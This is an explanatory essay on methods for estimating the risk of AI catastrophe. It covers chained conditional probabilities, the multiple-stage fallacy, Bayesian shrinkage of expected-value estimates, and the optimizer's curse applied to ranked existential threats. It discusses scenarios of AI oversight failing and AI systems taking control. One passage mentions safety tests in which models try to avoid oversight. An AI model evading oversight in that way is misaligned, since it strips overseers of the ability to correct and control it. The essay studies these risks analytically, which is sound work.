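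Cappelen and colleagues also consider a much longer period than Carlsmith does: the next few thousand years, in which small risks have time to accumulate. An oversight system with a constant 0.1% chance of failing each year would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand years. They define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but they don't count the loss of political control alone.

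This method is as sensitive to its inputs as Carlsmith's. With four safeguards, a pessimist who gives each a 10% chance of working when the ones before it have failed gets a 66% risk, while an optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.01%. They differ by a factor of nine on each safeguard's chance of failure and by a factor of 6,561 on the overall risk.

Dung objects that the four stories may not cover every way to survive. For example, many superhuman AI systems that nobody can oversee might exist at once, most of them misaligned. Humanity could still survive if the other systems would resist any one that tried to take control, much as no single person today can conquer the world.

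One reply is to define "oversight" broadly enough to include this case, and the original paper treated a stable conflict between AI systems as a limiting case of oversight. Dung answers that a broad definition doesn't help if the forecaster wasn't thinking of the case when choosing the number. The same problem affects the catch-all safeguard described earlier. Dung proposes using both methods. Survival stories give an upper bound on the risk, because they miss some ways to survive, and stories of destruction give a lower bound, because they miss some ways to be destroyed. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

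Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound and are willing to add a fifth story about competing AI systems. If that story had a 20% chance of saving humanity after the other four had failed, it would lower their middle estimate from 6.25% to 5%. They doubt that the method overestimates the risk by much. They compare it to a host estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away: illness, a better party, or a babysitter who cancels. The list is incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for some other reason.

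The analogy is weaker than it looks because a host knows from many parties why guests stay at home, but nobody has watched a species survive the arrival of extremely powerful AI. We therefore can't tell from experience whether the list covers most cases.

Dung's bounds also hold only if the probabilities that go into them are right. Carlsmith's 5.1% and the 6.25% from four even chances can't be used as lower and upper bounds to place the risk within about a percentage point, because they cover different periods and outcomes, and the even chances were only an illustration. With the pessimist's inputs, the upper bound is 66%. An error inside a chain can also make either bound wrong. If safeguards tend to fail together, as Grossi argued, and the forecaster hasn't allowed for it, the true risk could be above the upper bound.

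### Making the order of events part of the model

A model's structure can also be wrong because it ignores time. In a later essay, the same health economist compared the six-step chain to a hurdler running alone, where all that matters is whether the runner finishes. The economist's new model is a race between a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment, and other disasters such as a nuclear war, and whichever comes first decides the outcome.

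Respondents to the economist's survey also estimated dates, with a median between 2054 and 2057 for an AI catastrophe and 2060 for solving alignment. A model that uses only these medians always has alignment solved a few years too late, although about a fifth of the respondents expected it to come first. The economist ran thousands of simulations with dates drawn from the answers, and the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. The risk was roughly half as large if advanced AI was invented in 2070 rather than 2024, because the later date left more time to solve alignment.

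The fall of about a third is only partly reassuring, because some of it came from other disasters happening first. The model also assumes that a solution to alignment arrives all at once and removes the danger completely, but a partial solution, or one that careless developers ignore, would help less. Still, the comparison supports the essay's main point. Changing the model's structure lowered the estimate by about a third while every step kept its old probability, and more work on the six probabilities would not have revealed this effect.

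### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky argues that splitting an event into stages tends to produce estimates that are too low, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's original numbers for the last two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets gave 75%.

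In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's argument that the probability of a later stage should assume every earlier stage has been passed. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know this don't change their minds enough when they only imagine passing the earlier stages. For example, a candidate who has won four stages is stronger than the one Silver had in mind in August.

Suppose again, in the toy case, that one hidden fact sets all six steps to 0.3 or all six to 0.9. The first step has a 60% chance. If it happens, the higher value becomes more likely, which raises the second step's chance to 75%. The chances of the remaining steps, each given all the earlier ones, are 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%. Multiplying these six numbers gives the correct answer, 26.6%. A forecaster who mistakenly uses 60% for every step gets 4.7%.

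Carlsmith discusses this problem and two others. The first is that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so every extra step pushes the result down. If ten steps each have a 99% chance but a cautious forecaster writes 90% for each, the product falls from about 90% to about 35%. The second is the problem of omitted routes, where the conclusion can be true even if some of the steps are false.

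The reply to the charge of fallacy is that multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem and gives the right answer when the inputs are right. Carlsmith adds that some events need many things to happen, and that reducing an argument to one or two steps can hide this. Bias in one method also doesn't show that a direct guess would be better. Silver's forecast is weak evidence by itself, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and the markets in March reflected information that nobody had in August.

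Both sides are right, since the theorem holds and people often put the wrong numbers into it. Carlsmith seems to have avoided the worst of this error, because he raised the probability of the fourth step on the assumption that the second and third had happened. He also reworked the argument into three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only a weak check, because he knew the first answer and was trying to be consistent.

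### Checking a multi-step estimate

The forecaster multiplied 80% for highly capable AI, 5% for loss of control and 10% for everyone dying to get 0.4%, a calculation short enough to check by hand.

The most useful check is to look for a fact that would affect several steps. Suppose the forecaster thinks it equally likely that institutions will be competent or incompetent at handling dangerous AI. With competent institutions, the chance of losing control is 1% and the chance that everyone then dies is 2%. With incompetent ones, the chances are 9% and 18%. The averages are the original 5% and 10%, but the estimate becomes

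0.8 × (0.5 × 1% × 2% + 0.5 × 9% × 18%) ≈ 0.66%.

The original 10% was too low because a loss of control would be a sign that institutions are incompetent. If control is lost, the chance that everyone dies is 16.4%.

Other checks need little or no arithmetic:

- Merge two steps and estimate them directly. The last two steps imply a 0.5% chance that very capable AI escapes control and kills everyone. If the forecaster's direct answer is 2%, at least one of the numbers has to change.
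- Turn each step around. A 5% chance of losing control is a 95% chance of keeping it until 2100, which may sound too confident.
- For each step, ask how everyone could die without it. Then ask what could still save people if the earlier steps had all happened.
- Ask whether the order of events matters, and whether the model lets a solution arrive before the danger does.
- If several people supply the numbers, multiply each person's own answers before combining them. Use the arithmetic mean for a bet, and say so if the published figure is some other average.

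A forecaster who adds a missing route or links two steps should then use a lower chance of argument failure in the correction, because part of the original chance accounted for the mistakes they have now fixed.

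## Shrinking an expected-value estimate toward a prior

The probability of catastrophe does not by itself tell a donor or a government whether a particular safety project is worth paying for. That also depends on how far the project would lower the probability. Suppose a project costs $100 million, and its supporters estimate that it would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone. With the forecaster's 0.4% and 8 billion people alive, the estimated benefit is

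0.4% × 10% × 8 billion = 3.2 million lives,

or about $31 per life. The earlier corrections deal with the 0.4%. The 10% needs a correction of its own, because nobody has run such a project and measured what it did to the risk.

### Karnofsky's argument from restaurant reviews

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator, argues against taking such figures at face value. He compares a new restaurant, with three reviews averaging 5 stars, to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The older restaurant is the better bet, because three perfect reviews could easily be luck.

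The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate had a formula for this problem. It gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with *v* real reviews averaging *R* therefore scored

(*v* × *R* + 10 × 3.66) ÷ (*v* + 10).

With the same formula and average, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70. This adjustment is called *shrinkage*. It moves an estimate toward a prior, here the average rating, and moves less reliable estimates further. The site gave no formal reason for choosing ten imaginary reviews instead of one or 100, and Karnofsky recalled that the rankings changed dramatically when the site lowered the number.

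An estimate can need shrinking even if the method behind it is *unbiased*, meaning its errors average zero. Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, commented on Karnofsky's essay that someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on a second. Scores average 100 and few people are truly at 150, so a score that high probably includes some luck.

### The formula for normal distributions

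Estimates of a charity's value do not come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky measures reliability by the likely size of the error. Assume that the true values of projects follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Assume also that an estimate *E* equals the true value plus a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation *e*. The probability that the true value is *v* is then proportional to how common that value is, multiplied by how likely it is to produce the estimate:

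exp[−(*v* − *m*)² ÷ 2*s*²] × exp[−(*E* − *v*)² ÷ 2*e*²].

The product is another bell curve, so its mean lies at its peak, where (*v* − *m*) ÷ *s*² equals (*E* − *v*) ÷ *e*². Solving for *v* gives

adjusted value = (*m* ÷ *s*² + *E* ÷ *e*²) ÷ (1 ÷ *s*² + 1 ÷ *e*²).

This is the average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the standard deviation squared). Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked out the mathematics for the essay.

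In Karnofsky's examples, the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the estimate is 10. The formula for the adjusted value then reduces to 10 ÷ (1 + *e*²), where *e* is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The adjusted value is 5 if *e* is 1, but it falls to 1 if *e* is 3 and to about 0.1 if *e* is 10.

Independent evidence reduces the shrinkage. Averaging nine independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 3, cuts the error to 1 and raises the adjusted value from 1 to 5. Nine estimates that all rely on the same guess would help much less.

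### When a larger claim is worth less

Karnofsky also applied the formula to *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if refused. The victim might reason that even if the threat is 99.99% likely to be empty, paying is worthwhile if enough people are threatened, because a threat to harm *X* people still has an expected toll of 0.0001 × *X*, which grows without limit as *X* increases.

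Suppose instead that the claim is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of *X* too. With the same prior as before, the adjusted value is

*X* ÷ (*X*² + 1).

This is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10, and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. It falls as the stranger's claim grows beyond 1.

The result depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error stayed at 3, the adjusted value would be *X* ÷ 10, which would always rise with the claim. If the error grew only as the square root of *X*, the adjusted value would be *X* ÷ (*X* + 1), which keeps rising toward 1. A larger claim gets a smaller adjusted value only if the error grows faster than the square root of the claim.

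That is a fair assumption about a stranger who can name any number. It fits a project to prevent extinction less well, because the number of people at risk is known and most of the uncertainty is about how much the project would reduce the risk. Shrinking the 10% separately keeps that uncertainty apart from the size of the population.

### What heavy tails change

The normal prior gives very little probability to large values. In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, Steven Kaas (2013) points out that it makes a true value of 10 about 10²² times less likely than a value of 0. Kaas's reply was funded by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk and seeks donations for that work, but anyone can check the arithmetic. If the prior and the error both have a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 or more should occur less than once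 in a trillion attempts. Seeing one is therefore good reason to suspect that the prior or the assumed error is wrong.

Kaas also quotes Carl Shulman's observation that vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. Under a normal prior, the chance that a charity is more than seven standard deviations above the median is one in hundreds of billions, so some differences that researchers have found would be virtually impossible.

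A *heavy-tailed* prior makes extreme values rare but not astronomically rare. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025) compares a normal prior with two heavier-tailed ones, the double exponential and the Cauchy. A normal prior pulls the estimated ability of an exceptional player too far toward the average, which the paper calls the "Clemente problem" after the baseball hitter Roberto Clemente. The table below applies the three priors to an estimate of 10. Each prior puts half of all true values within 0.67 of zero, so they differ mainly in their tails.

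| Standard deviation of the error | Normal prior | Double exponential prior | Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.61 |

Tweedie's formula, a general result used in *The Horseshoe+ Estimator of Ultra-Sparse Signals* (2015), explains the pattern. When the error has a standard deviation of 1, the correction to an estimate equals the slope of the logarithm of the estimates' probability density at that point. Under a normal prior, the slope gets steeper as estimates grow, so the correction grows without limit. Under a double exponential prior, the correction levels off. Under priors with still heavier tails, such as the Cauchy, it falls toward zero, and *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors* (2026) shows that it becomes inversely proportional to the size of the estimate.

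Shrinking toward a prior whose tails are too thin can be worse than not shrinking at all. In simulated experiments in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), shrinkage with a normal prior did worse than using the unadjusted estimates when the true effects had very heavy tails.

A heavy-tailed prior protects an extreme estimate from shrinkage only if extreme errors are rarer than extreme true values. But errors can have heavy tails too. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) cites a 1961 paper in which the statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that someone who expects heavy-tailed errors will discount outlying observations. An estimate of how much a project reduces the risk from AI may multiply several guesses, each of which could be wrong by a factor of ten, so enormous errors are quite likely.

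### Which prior fits work against catastrophe?

Karnofsky, as quoted by Kaas, thinks the crucial question is whether the prior probability of an impact of at least *X* falls faster than *X* rises. The Cauchy prior is exactly the boundary case. If the error is as large as the claim, the adjusted value under a Cauchy prior levels off at about 0.64 as claims grow. The adjusted value eventually falls toward zero if the prior has a thinner tail. With a thicker tail it keeps growing, so a stranger could always succeed by naming a larger number.

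Kaas argues that work against catastrophe can do well even on the sceptical side of that boundary. In his example, the chance that a charity saves at least *X* lives per million dollars is (10 ÷ *X*)^1.5. A charity then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving at least 1,000 lives, the level he assumes for international aid, and a 1 in a million chance of saving at least 100,000, the level he assumes for reducing existential risk. The higher level is a thousand times less likely but worth a hundred times more, so evidence about ten times as strong would make up the difference. Kaas adds that most charities in a group of a million would be obviously poor candidates, and that everyday evidence often overcomes longer odds, as when a traveller recognizes a friend in a foreign country.

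Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, replies that his prior is about expected values, which vary much less than outcomes. Several of a naive investor's 100 investments might make enormous gains, yet Karnofsky would give all 100 an expected value below zero. A history of hugely successful projects does not show that anyone could have picked them in advance. He also argues that his conclusions do not depend on a normal prior, because a very vague estimate has little effect under many other priors too.

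The distinction between expected values and outcomes answers examples of lucky successes well, but it is weaker against Shulman's example. Donors can know from trials and government statistics that vaccination is unusually cheap before they pay for it, so expected values also differ by factors of hundreds. This counts strongly against a normal prior, but it does not show how far the tail extends for projects whose results nobody can measure. The most defensible prior has a heavier tail than the normal, but one that still falls faster than the claimed benefit rises. Under such a prior, a weak argument for an enormous benefit loses most of its force, while a well-supported one can keep much of it.

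### Why doubt raises one estimate and lowers another

Shrinkage and the argument-flaw floor both average an unreliable estimate with what one would believe without it. They are therefore compatible, even though shrinkage lowers estimates and the floor raises them. Doubt raises a tiny probability of disaster because what one would otherwise believe is usually higher, and it lowers a huge estimate of benefit because the prior is lower.

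Ord and Karnofsky disagreed about this in the comments on the 2011 essay. Karnofsky objected to the passage in *Probing the Improbable* that allows for a 90% chance that the method is wrong and still finds a large effect. He thought such allowances only look cautious. Ord replied that his method followed the same probability theory, but that normal and log-normal priors were wrong for cases like the collider.

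A fixed allowance for error is safer for a probability than for a benefit. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so a 10% weight on the fallback adds at most ten percentage points. Benefits have no such ceiling, so a fixed weight of even 0.01% on an unlimited claim can outweigh everything else. In 2014 Karnofsky clarified that he applied the adjustment to the expected value of an action and did not want people to lower uncertain probabilities. He rejected an argument from modesty in which someone who feels too unsure to assign less than a one-in-a-million chance that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives concludes that it will save 10⁴⁴ on average. The floor does not justify stopping at one in a million either, because the fallback probability for so specific a claim could be far lower.

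The estimate for the $100 million project needs both corrections. Under the usual assumptions of a 10% chance that the argument fails and a 5% probability of catastrophe if it does, the probability of catastrophe is 0.86%. Supporters estimate that the project would remove 10% of the risk. Suppose that similar projects have an average effect of zero, since some backfire, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and that the error in the supporters' estimate has a standard deviation of seven points. The formula for normal distributions then reduces their estimate to 10% ÷ (1 + 49) = 0.2%.

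| Corrections made | Probability of catastrophe | Share of the risk removed | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 10% | 3.2 million | $31 |
| Probability only | 0.86% | 10% | 6.9 million | $15 |
| Share only | 0.4% | 0.2% | 64,000 | $1,560 |
| Both | 0.86% | 0.2% | 138,000 | $730 |

The risk is more than twice what the forecaster calculated, but the project is worth less than a twentieth of what its supporters said. Its cost per life is still below the $1,000 that Kaas uses for international aid. With a Cauchy prior of the kind in the earlier table, the share removed would be about 1% and the cost about $140 per life.

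Multiplying the two corrected figures assumes that the project works equally well whether or not the forecaster's argument is sound. But more than half of the 0.86% comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, in which case a project designed around it might be useless. If the project helps only when the argument is sound, the relevant probability is 0.9 × 0.4% = 0.36%, and the cost rises to about $1,740 per life. Doubt about an argument can therefore raise the estimated risk without raising the value of work based on that argument. Such doubt is a reason to favour projects that would help against many routes to catastrophe.

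### Does anyone have a prior to shrink toward?

Christian Smith, who was the main analyst on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models for most of his two and a half years there, doubts that such adjustments are possible in practice. He accepts on Coverage Critic that they may work well for an organization with many past estimates and accurate measurements of the results. Donors rarely have such records, because few charities have had their impact rigorously measured and many of the causes are new. There are no measured results to compare with estimates of AI catastrophe.

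Karnofsky says he cannot usefully state his prior for charities and prefers to rely on intuition, which he believes draws on far more information than he could put into a formula. Smith finds this odd, since anyone who can draw a prior can also do the calculation. He concludes that Karnofsky's method is ordinary critical thinking and that calling it Bayesian makes it sound more rigorous than it is.

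As with fallback probabilities, Bayesians reply that a donor who refuses to state a prior still uses one. Taking the estimate of 10 literally means assuming that true values have an unlimited spread, and ignoring it means assuming that they have none. A donor who treats the estimate as worth 2, when the error has a standard deviation of 3 and the prior mean is 0, acts as though true values had a standard deviation of 1.5, a figure that other people could challenge if the donor stated it.

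The reply shows what the prior is but doesn't justify it, so Smith's objection stands. David Barry, a reader of GiveWell's essay, showed how much a guess about the spread of cost-effectiveness among charities can matter. He assumed that a charity saving a life for $100 was better than 95% of its peers. A typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% differed by a factor of 10,000, but for $260 if they differed by a factor of ten.

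The formula is therefore more useful for testing a decision than for producing a precise value. If the $100 million project beats the alternatives under every prior that seems reasonable, the missing data matters little. If it beats them only under a Cauchy prior, the decision depends on an untestable assumption about the tail.

### How Karnofsky's view of AI risk changed

Karnofsky never held that shrinkage rules out work against extinction, and in 2014 he wrote that he had long considered reducing global catastrophic risks a promising cause. He was more sceptical about AI. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), he recalls that when he first met the concern about AI in 2007, he assumed experts had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. Most of the MIRI supporters he met seemed to argue that even an infinitesimal chance of success would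 make MIRI the best charity, although MIRI itself opposed such arguments.

He changed his mind between 2012 and 2015. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he found that AI researchers were mostly uninterested in the question and often had no specific reason to dismiss it. The favourable reception of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* surprised him, and he found the published criticisms unconvincing. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, so experts' silence was weaker evidence than he had thought. He also learned that leading advocates generally argued for probabilities of at least 1% or 10% in the key scenarios.

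Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from a sceptic to an advocate of supporting work on AI risk. He changed his mind mostly because of new evidence about the experts and the arguments, and he did not retract the case for shrinkage. He still thought it unwise to bet on an idea just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaws.

Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. According to Clearer Thinking, he focuses on designing its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks as its models become more capable. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, reports that he believes humanity is handling the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as possible. He also argues there that a leading AI company can reduce the risk by developing cheap safety measures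 that its competitors might adopt.

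## Correcting for having picked the largest of many estimates

A donor may have chosen the $100 million project from a long list because its estimated benefit was the highest. The highest estimate in a comparison tends to be too high, even when every estimate comes from an unbiased method. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and worked out how large it can be. The effect could also inflate estimates of AI catastrophe if people compared many threats to humanity and then focused on the one that looked largest.

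### Why the winner tends to disappoint

Suppose three options are all worth zero. An analyst who doesn't know this estimates each one separately, with a normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The analyst then picks the option with the highest estimate. The highest of three such estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average.

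This gap is the *expected disappointment*. It is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, so doubling that doubles the gap to 1.7. The gap also grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly.

| Number of equally good options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

If a donor compared ten projects that had no effect, each with the seven-point error assumed for the $100 million project, the one with the largest estimated effect would appear to remove about 11% of the risk on average.

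Unbiased estimates cannot prevent this, because an option is more likely to come first when its error is positive. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that compares the winner, which has the highest estimate, with the option that is truly best:

1. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate.
2. The winner's true value is no higher than the best option's true value.
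3. The winner's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own.
4. The best option's excess averages zero, because its estimate is unbiased. The winner's average excess must be zero or more.

The expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were a fixed distance apart. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaces the disappointments they first published, which were too low. When the distance is one standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. When the distance is two standard deviations, the figures are 0.21 and 92%.

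The effect is also smaller when the estimates share errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each is equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the largest estimate is too high. If the errors are always the same, that chance is 50%, and the error in the largest estimate averages zero. Similarly, analysts who overrate every danger by the same factor would still rank the dangers correctly, although all their figures would be too high.

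*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, stresses that the curse makes people too optimistic about the option they choose but doesn't make it a bad choice. The option with the highest estimate is still the best bet if all the estimates are equally reliable.

### When some estimates are less reliable

Estimates of existential risk vary in reliability, so choosing the project with the highest estimate can be a mistake. Suppose the true values of a set of projects average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. One project has an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 1, and another has an estimate of 5 with a standard error of 3. The shrinkage formula for normal distributions reduces the first estimate to 1.5 and the second to 0.5, so the project with the lower original estimate is the better choice.

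A long list makes this worse, because the least reliable estimates collect at the top. With 50 projects of each kind, the highest estimate averages 3.2 among the reliable ones and 7.1 among the unreliable ones. The true values of those two top-ranked projects average 1.6 and 0.7, respectively.

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu analysed a similar problem in a 2012 paper on skill and luck, which the blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains. When luck strongly influences results, many of the highest performers are moderately skilled people who were very lucky, because moderate skill is much more common than exceptional skill. The very best results can then indicate less skill than slightly lower ones.

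The same reversal occurs in the project example if the donor can't tell which estimates are reliable. Projects estimated at 2.5 would have an average true value of 0.64, while those estimated at 4.5 would average 0.52, because the higher estimate is mainly a sign that a project belongs to the unreliable group.

Some data from outside the models fit this pattern. In a study of 49,000 Swedish men, average cognitive test scores rose with later earnings up to about 600,000 kronor a year, then levelled off and dipped slightly among the highest earners. Family advantages could also produce this result, so it only weakly supports the explanation from luck.

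### titotal's model of ranked threats

In June 2026 a blogger who writes as titotal applied the curse to existential risk. titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, simulated someone who ranks many possible threats by their probability of wiping out humanity:

1. Each threat gets a true probability of at least 1 in 10 million from a *power law*, under which large values are rare. With the default settings, one threat in ten has a true probability above 1 in a million, one in a hundred has a probability above 1 in 100,000, and so on.
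2. The evaluator's estimate is the true probability multiplied by a random error. The error has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about 68% of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. The simulation cuts any estimate above 100% down to 100%.
3. The evaluator does this for 100 threats and picks the one with the highest estimate.
4. The simulation repeats the process thousands of times and compares the winner's estimate with its true probability.

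The winner typically appeared to have about a 1% chance of destroying humanity, while its true probability was around one in a million. The median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000.

titotal then varied the inputs one at a time. The power law's *exponent* controls how quickly large risks become rare, and a higher exponent makes them rarer.

| Input | Default | Alternative | Median overestimate |
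|---|---|---|---|
| Number of threats | 100 | 10 | About 1,000 times |
| Number of threats | 100 | 1,000 | About a million times |
| Standard deviation of the error | 2 orders of magnitude | 1 or 3 | About 100 times smaller or larger |
| Exponent | 2 | 4 | Little change |
| Exponent | 2 | 1.5 | Noticeably smaller |
| General bias | None | Evaluator underrates every threat 1,000-fold on average | Still about ten times too high |

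Changing several inputs at once can remove the overestimate. With only ten threats, small errors, a very low exponent and a strong bias against doom, the threat with the largest estimate can even be underestimated. With the opposite settings, the overestimate reached a factor of a trillion. An error that large is possible only if the true probability is below one in a trillion, since no estimate can exceed 100%.

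titotal chose a power law because the sizes of earthquakes, wars, terrorist attacks and many other dangers roughly follow one, often with an exponent between 2 and 3. But those patterns compare small and large events of one kind, such as small and large earthquakes, and titotal accepts that they may not hold between different kinds of threat. The size of the errors comes from how widely experts disagree. In one survey described by titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, AI experts' answers about extinction within five years ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

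The headline factor also overstates how far someone who accepts the model should lower an estimate, because it is a median and decisions should use the mean. Under the default assumptions, a threat with an estimate of 1% has a mean true probability of about 1 in 80,000. The mean is higher than the median because a few such threats really do have a high probability. Someone who accepts the model should still divide the 1% estimate by about 800.

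A second simulation supports Denrell and Liu's point about reliability. titotal made half of the 100 threats "grounded", with estimates subject to errors of one order of magnitude, and half "speculative", with errors of two. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but was actually a quarter as dangerous. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimates the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war. titotal argues that someone who made those estimates but thought the AI one much less certain could reasonably conclude that nuclear war was the greater danger.

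### Does the model assume its conclusion?

A reader posting as Jack_S correctly objected that titotal's model leaves almost no room for high-probability threats. In the default version, each of the 100 threats has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a true probability above 1%, so the chance that at least one does is about 0.1%. Under these assumptions, an evaluator who reports 5% for AI is almost certainly wrong.

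A small change to this assumption greatly changes the result. Suppose one threat in a hundred has a true probability of 5%, and the rest follow the power law. A 5% threat is about 11 times as likely as one of the others to get an estimate close to 1%. A threat with that estimate then has about a 10% chance of being one of the 5% threats. Its mean probability is about 0.5%, so the 1% estimate is too high by a factor of 2 instead of 800.

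No data can show whether one in a hundred threats or one in a million is that dangerous, and titotal says the power law is the most likely reason the argument would be wrong. The simulation therefore explains well what follows if serious threats are extremely rare, but it is not evidence that they are rare.

Another reader, dan.pandori, thought that titotal had made the true risks too similar and the errors too large. titotal responded with a run in which the exponent and the standard deviation of the error were both 1.5. The true risks then varied much more, but the median overestimate was still more than 100. Clara Torres Latorre added that including more threats would not help because, although it widens the range of true risks, it also creates more chances for a very large error.

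The 2022 tournament gives some support to the complaint about the errors. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. If the estimates are lognormally distributed, their standard deviation is about 1.25 orders of magnitude. By titotal's rule that each order of magnitude changes the result 100-fold, the median overestimate would fall from a factor of 60,000 to about 2,000. Pooling many people's answers should reduce the error further. But titotal points out that actual errors may be larger than disagreements, since people can share a mistake.

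Even a reader who finds the model convincing should allow for the chance that it is wrong. Suppose the reader gives it a 90% chance of being sound and would otherwise accept an estimate of 1%. The correction formula gives

0.9 × (1 ÷ 80,000) + 0.1 × 1% ≈ 0.1%.

Almost all of this comes from the 10% chance that the model fails. The estimate falls tenfold, much less than 800-fold. Lowering the estimate to 1 in 10,000 would require about 99% confidence in the model. titotal does not claim nearly that much confidence, and warns readers not to trust the model blindly.

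### When the curse applies to AI

The optimizer's curse affects an estimate only if it was chosen partly for its size. Jack_S argued that several people had identified AI as a danger, often long before anyone quantified or ranked the threats, so it was never chosen for having the highest of many random guesses. Later supporters were persuaded by arguments and, more recently, by the behaviour of AI systems.

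titotal had anticipated part of this objection. Yudkowsky rated a war with nanotechnology as the top threat in 1999 and changed to AI in the early 2000s. That is a ranking, even if an informal one. Yudkowsky and Bostrom then influenced many of the people who made later estimates. titotal adds that interviewers ask people for their estimate of the risk from AI, and not from supervolcanoes, because others have already ranked AI as a serious threat.

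Both accounts are partly right, so the correction depends on which estimate is under discussion and where it came from, including how many others it was compared with. Ord's book gives estimates for ten threats, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes its warning that they are meant only to show the right order of magnitude. titotal would also count threats that people considered briefly and dismissed, such as "grey goo", a swarm of self-replicating nanomachines. That seems right for any threat that a plausible error could have put first, but other threats add almost nothing to the correction.

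If someone's high estimate was the reason AI got attention, that estimate is suspect, but this doesn't apply to a later estimate by someone else whose errors are independent of the first person's. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament made their estimates long after AI had become prominent, yet their median was far below the AI experts'. They evidently did not just copy the figures in circulation, though they could still have used them as a starting point.

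In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that the effect of repeated selection can depend on whether errors are independent over time. They simulated 50 firms, each with high or low skill, whose performance was the sum of skill and luck. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. When luck came from a distribution with very heavy tails and each firm kept its initial luck for life, the share of skilled firms rose at first but eventually fell back to about half, where it had started, because most of the survivors were firms with extremely good initial luck. When each firm drew new luck every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising.

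An argument for AI catastrophe that survives twenty years of discussion resembles one of these surviving firms. If each new group of readers judges it by the same unexamined assumption, its survival adds little evidence. Tests that could have counted against the argument are more like new draws of luck. Rapid AI progress is evidence of this kind, because the people who first ranked the threats could not have caused it by overestimating the risk. Safety tests in which models try to avoid oversight are weaker evidence, because researchers choose what to test. Neither directly measures the chance that a loss of control would kill everyone, so an early error about that step could persist.

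The curse is probably a minor worry for the forecaster with the 0.4% estimate. The number is low, and the forecaster did not choose AI because 0.4% was the largest estimate on a list. A donor who picks AI over nine other threats because someone estimated its risk at 10% has much more reason to adjust that estimate.

### Remedies and their limits

Smith and Winkler recommend replacing every estimate with its *posterior mean*, the adjusted value that shrinkage produces. They call this method "disciplined skepticism". It reduced the $100 million project's estimated effect from 10% to 0.2%. If the prior and the error size are right, the 0.2% needs no further correction, however many projects the donor compared, because it already accounts for the fact that most estimates as high as 10% result from large errors.

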